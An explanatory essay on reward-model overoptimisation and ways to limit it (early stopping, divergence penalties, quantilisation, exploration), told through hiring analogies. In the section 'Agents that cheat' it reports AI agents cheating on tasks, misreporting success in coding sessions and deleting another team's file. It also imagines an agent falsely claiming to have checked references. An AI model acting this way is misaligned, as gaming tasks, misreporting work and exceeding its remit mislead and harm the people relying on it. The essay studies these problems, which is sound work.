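Researchers in reinforcement learning often need to restrain a program, much as a dating platform restrains its members by showing them only seven candidates. Such a program tries actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn more reward. Its way of choosing actions is its *policy*. In chess the reward can be the goal itself, because the rules determine who has won. Chatbot developers want helpful answers, but no rule can identify these, and the developers can't ask people to judge every answer. They therefore train a second program, a *reward model*, to approximate people's preferences, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. Its scores are a proxy, like those of a hiring test that a firm has fitted to the records of past staff.

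### When the score rises and the result falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system pursues such a proxy too far. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

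One method was *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. An employer who hires the top scorer out of *n* applicants follows the same procedure. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the optimised choices have moved from the original ones. For best-of-n it is K = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 for 10 applicants, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. If *d* is the square root of K, the gold score followed the formula

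*d*(α − β*d*)

where α reflects the early gains and β the later damage. The researchers chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and then found that it predicted results up to 60,000.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score peaks when *n* is about 150, and the whole gain disappears only when *n* reaches about 24 million. Going somewhat past the peak does little harm in this example, since choosing from 1,000 instead of 150 loses less than 5% of the gain. With a larger β, the peak would come at a smaller *n*.

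Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage, most of which Gao and colleagues attribute to extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers may be better within the usual range, so a reward model learns to favour length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than people want. Normally distributed noise alone couldn't explain the fall in the gold score, because the score would then keep rising, as quality did in the bookkeeping model. The experiment also left out mistakes people make when judging answers, such as preferring one that only looks right, so the gap between reward and goal could be wider in practice.

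More recent work relates the safe amount of pressure to the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of pressure. Once K exceeds ln M, more pressure brings no further gain and may do harm. On this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

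For best-of-*n*, K is close to ln *n* − 1, so the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A firm that built its test from a few dozen comparisons between past bookkeepers would gain little by using it on 5,000 applicants. The theory assumes normally distributed quality, and Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested it with human preferences. In their main experiment, a formula using ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

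### Agents that cheat

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Current AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, do sometimes cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often they cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

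Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent told to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was using. The estimates are imprecise, and Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, had a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the differences between the best and worst models are too large to be chance, so frequent cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of training on rewards.

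The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. It warns that such behaviour could mislead users when success is hard to verify. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. An agent used in hiring could also misreport success. If it had to check the references of forty applicants, it might contact thirty referees and report that it had finished, and the employer might not find out for months.

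These results are a reason to check an agent's work, but they don't imply that developers should stop using rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system pursuing a fixed proxy causes a disaster, while random behaviour is safe but useless. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces good outcomes. The right amount is hard to find, and researchers have proposed several procedures for finding it.

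### Stopping early

A firm that can't tell in time when optimising a proxy has begun to harm its goal needs a rule for when to stop, based on what it can observe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives such a rule for systems whose designers can estimate how far the proxy might differ from the goal.

One method treats the proxy and the goal as two directions and the difference between them as an angle. The designers don't know the goal's direction, but they choose the largest angle they think could separate it from the proxy. At each step, they check how the system's behaviour is about to change, and stop if the change might make the result worse for any goal within that angle.

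In the earlier example of speed and fit, the firm values both equally but rewards only speed, so the angle is 45°. Under the rule, it should stop once an extra unit of speed would reduce fit by more than one unit. The firm that started at 3 for each therefore stops once it has used up its spare resources, because the next small increase in speed would reduce fit at a rate of 1.5 units for each unit of speed gained. Its total value is then 6.58, compared with 4.25 if it had maximised speed.

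The result depends on choosing a large enough angle. Suppose the firm wrongly believes that fit matters only a tenth as much as speed, which corresponds to an angle of about 6°. It then continues until each extra unit of speed loses ten units of fit, and its total falls from 6 to 5.05. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the angle is too small, their method can do as much damage in the worst case as not stopping at all. A firm that chooses too large an angle stops earlier than it needs to.

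The rule also requires the firm to know how behaviour is changing. A personnel department can count how many referees its recruiters telephone, even if it doesn't know how much fit is falling. When the count drops, the department could pause the time-to-fill target without waiting three years to see how the new staff turn out. But recruiters who knew about the rule could keep the count up by making shorter calls.

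### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a system moves away from a policy they already trust. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty based on KL divergence worked much like early stopping. The penalty didn't improve the system's gold score at a given distance from its starting point, although they noted that this result might depend on their settings.

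In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argued for a different measure of the distance between policies. They consider a proxy that correlates with the goal under the trusted policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising it leads to a worse result than the trusted policy would have given. They recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when a new policy often makes choices that the trusted policy rarely makes.

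If *r* is the correlation under the trusted policy and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the gain in the goal is at least:

(gain in the proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*

Both gains are in standard deviations. Suppose the trusted policy is to pick an applicant at random, and the new one is to pick at random from the top fraction *f* by test score. Then χ² is 1/*f* − 1. The table uses the correlation of 0.71 from the bookkeeping model.

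| Employer picks at random from | Guaranteed gain in quality | Gain if quality and errors are normal |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Top quarter | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Top fifth | None | 0.99 |
| Top tenth | None | 1.24 |

The guarantee is very cautious because it holds whatever the errors look like, including the heavy-tailed ones discussed earlier. An employer who insisted on it would never select more narrowly than about the top quarter, and if the errors were normally distributed, she would give up a good deal of quality.

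A firm can also stay close to its usual practice without a formula. For example, it could let a new score decide one hire in four and let managers choose the others as before. If the score turned out to be useless or harmful, three quarters of the hires would be unaffected.

### Drawing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* in 2015 as a way to optimise a proxy without choosing its most extreme option. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, a quantiliser starts with a distribution of options that people trust on average, keeps only the best-scoring fraction, and chooses from it at random.

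Suppose 1,000 people apply for a bookkeeping job, and five of them submit fabricated applications that outscore all the others. An employer who hires the top scorer will always hire one of those five, while an employer who picks at random from the top 100 will do so only 5% of the time.

With this lottery, the employer will probably miss the best honest applicant. The table again uses the bookkeeping model, on the assumption that the five people behind the fabricated applications are of average quality.

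| Employer picks at random from | Chance of a fabricated application | Average quality, five fabricated | Average quality, all honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer only | 100% | 0.00 | 2.29 |
| Top 10 | 50% | 1.01 | 1.87 |
| Top 30 | 17% | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| Top 100 | 5% | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| All 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If every application is honest, drawing from the top 100 gives up nearly half of the quality that the top scorer would have brought. An employer choosing between these two methods should prefer the lottery only if she thinks there is at least a 47% chance that the pool contains the five fabrications. But if a dishonest bookkeeper would do real damage, so that the five have a quality of −20, the required chance falls to about 5%. Quantilisation therefore makes most sense when the worst hire would do far more harm than the best hire would do good.

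If the proxy overestimates options by at most *c* on average across the trusted distribution, it overestimates the quantiliser's choice by at most *c*/*f* on average. In the worst case, all the overestimation is in the top fraction *f*, where the quantiliser is 1/*f* times as likely as a random draw to choose each option. For example, if hiring at random would lead to average fraud losses of $1,000, drawing from the top tenth could lead to average losses of at most $10,000. An employer willing to risk only $5,000 could draw from the top fifth instead.

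Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted distribution comes from and how anyone can estimate *c*. They also point out that a smaller *f* seems to improve performance until things go wrong, perhaps suddenly. An employer who had drawn from the top 100 for several years without meeting a fraud might be tempted to try the top 20.

In hiring, other people can also change the distribution of applications. If one person's 100 fabricated applications fill the top 100 places, the lottery always picks a fabricated one. To prevent this, the employer would have to verify identities before the draw. She could also check the references of whoever she draws and draw again if the check fails, which would protect her better than widening the lottery.

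### Exploring uncertain candidates

All these methods limit how far an employer relies on her present score, but they don't improve it. To improve it, she needs results for applicants she would normally reject. In reinforcement learning, choosing what currently looks best is *exploitation*, and trying something uncertain to learn about it is *exploration*.

One common method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction. Suppose a firm has interviewed 200 accounting graduates and hired 60, or 30%. It has interviewed only five self-taught bookkeepers and hired one, or 20%. A program that only exploits will keep choosing accounting graduates. A program that explores might add two standard errors to each rate, where the standard error measures how imprecise the estimate is.

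| Group | Past interviews | Hired | Bonus | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting graduates | 200 | 30% | 6 points | 36% |
| Self-taught applicants | 5 | 20% | 36 points | 56% |

The exploring program now favours self-taught applicants. If they continue to succeed 20% of the time, their bonus shrinks, and after about 24 interviews the program goes back to the graduates. If their true success rate is 40%, the firm will probably discover a good source of staff that the exploiting program would never have found.

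Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using past applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared the company's human screeners with programs that chose whom to interview. Some programs relied only on predicted success, while another added a bonus for uncertainty. Success meant receiving and accepting an offer.

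The researchers addressed the selective labels problem partly by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those the company had not interviewed. This works only if the records contain whatever led the screeners to choose some applicants and reject others.

They also used differences in leniency between screeners, who were assigned to applicants effectively at random. Suppose a strict screener interviews 10 of 100 applicants, of whom three are hired, and a lenient one interviews 20 of a similar 100, of whom five are hired. The ten extra interviews produced two more hires, so borderline applicants succeed about 20% of the time. If borderline applicants with high scores from a program succeed more often than those with low scores, the company would have done better to follow the program.

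By these estimates, both kinds of program would have raised the *hiring yield*, the share of interviewed applicants who end up hired. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 10% of the people the company interviewed. The exploring program would have raised this share to 23%, while the programs that only exploited would have cut it to 5% or less. The company had less experience with these applicants, so predictions about them were more uncertain and the exploring program gave them larger bonuses.

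This is good evidence that a firm doesn't always have to choose between diversity and a high hiring yield. But the evidence comes from a simulation on old records, and an offer shows only that an applicant impressed the company's interviewers. If those interviewers were biased, the exploring program would learn their bias too, though from a wider range of applicants.

Exploration also seems to conflict with the remedies for overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues mention "pessimistic" methods, which lower a system's estimate of an option when there is little evidence for it, whereas an exploring program raises it. Both can be right because they serve different purposes. A firm hiring a single finance director should mark down an applicant it knows little about, since it will have few chances to use what it learns, but a firm that interviews 500 trainees every year can use some of those interviews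 to learn. A dating app could do the same by reserving one of a user's daily profiles for somebody whose appeal it can't yet predict.

### Reaching a goal without aiming at it

Some writers go further and argue that people reach certain goals best by not pursuing them. *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, makes a similar argument about computer searches. They used a program that repeatedly varied and selected controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. One version selected the controllers whose robots finished closest to the exit. The other, called *novelty search*, selected controllers whose robots finished far from where earlier robots had finished, whether or not that was near the exit.

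In a maze with dead ends close to the exit, the version that aimed at the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts, while novelty search succeeded in 39. The robot had to move away from the exit before it could reach it, which lowered its score in the first version. Novelty search gave no credit for returning to a familiar dead end, so it kept spreading through the maze until a robot happened to reach the exit.

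Lehman and Stanley also found a limit to novelty search. When they removed part of the maze's outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering outside. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts and the version that aimed at the exit succeeded in 2, but the difference was not significant. Novelty is useful only when there are few enough ways to be new, or when most of them provide information that helps the search.

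The maze results support abandoning objectives less strongly than they first appear to. Straight-line distance was a poor measure from the start, and a score based on distance along the corridors would have led the robot to the exit. Novelty search also used some knowledge of the goal, because the researchers defined novelty by where the robot finished rather than, say, by how often it turned left. They still had to check whether a robot had reached the exit.

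The economist John Kay made a similar argument about people and companies in *Obliquity* (2010). He argued that when a goal is complex and nobody fully understands how to reach it, people do better by pursuing other things that tend to lead to it. One of his examples is ICI, a British chemical company that once described its purpose as the responsible application of chemistry. In the 1990s it began to emphasise shareholder value instead, and it later declined and lost its independence.

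Kay's examples make the idea plausible, but he chose them knowing how they had turned out. ICI might have declined anyway, and a fair test would also count companies that pursued profit directly and prospered. His argument is stronger as advice about methods than as advice to stop caring about the result. A man who joins a walking club because he likes walking may meet someone who suits him better than anyone he would have found with a checklist, but he still has to notice that he likes her and ask her out.

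### Where people differ from programs

The small reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments stayed the same during optimisation, but applicants adapt to the selection procedure. If they learn that an employer draws at random from the top 100, someone ranked 50th has no reason to cheat her way to first, but someone ranked 150th has a reason to cheat her way into the draw. If a program gives a bonus for uncertainty, applicants may leave out ordinary details to make themselves harder to predict. A procedure that is safe against random errors may therefore fail once people know about it.

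Employers also have far fewer trials to learn from. Aouad and colleagues used 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions to evaluate their reward models. Suppose a new hiring method raises the share of bookkeepers who stay for three years from 60% to 70%. A firm would need about 350 hires under each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten bookkeepers a year, those 700 hires would take 70 years, and the job would change in that time. Large employers and job platforms can run such tests, but a small firm has to rely on their results, which may not apply to it.

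Finally, discarding a language model's answers does the model no harm, whereas an experiment in hiring can leave somebody without a job. An applicant who loses a place to a lottery or an uncertainty bonus bears part of the burden of the employer's learning, while future applicants get most of the benefit. Someone hired as an experiment may have left a secure job to accept. If the program uses race or sex to estimate its uncertainty about applicants, the experiment may also be illegal in some countries.

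An employer can make exploration fairer by confining it to applicants whose scores are too close to separate, or by adding interviews for uncertain candidates. Extra interviews take staff time, but they don't take interviews away from the applicants at the top of the list. If there is only one vacancy, though, the employer can't add another job in the same way.
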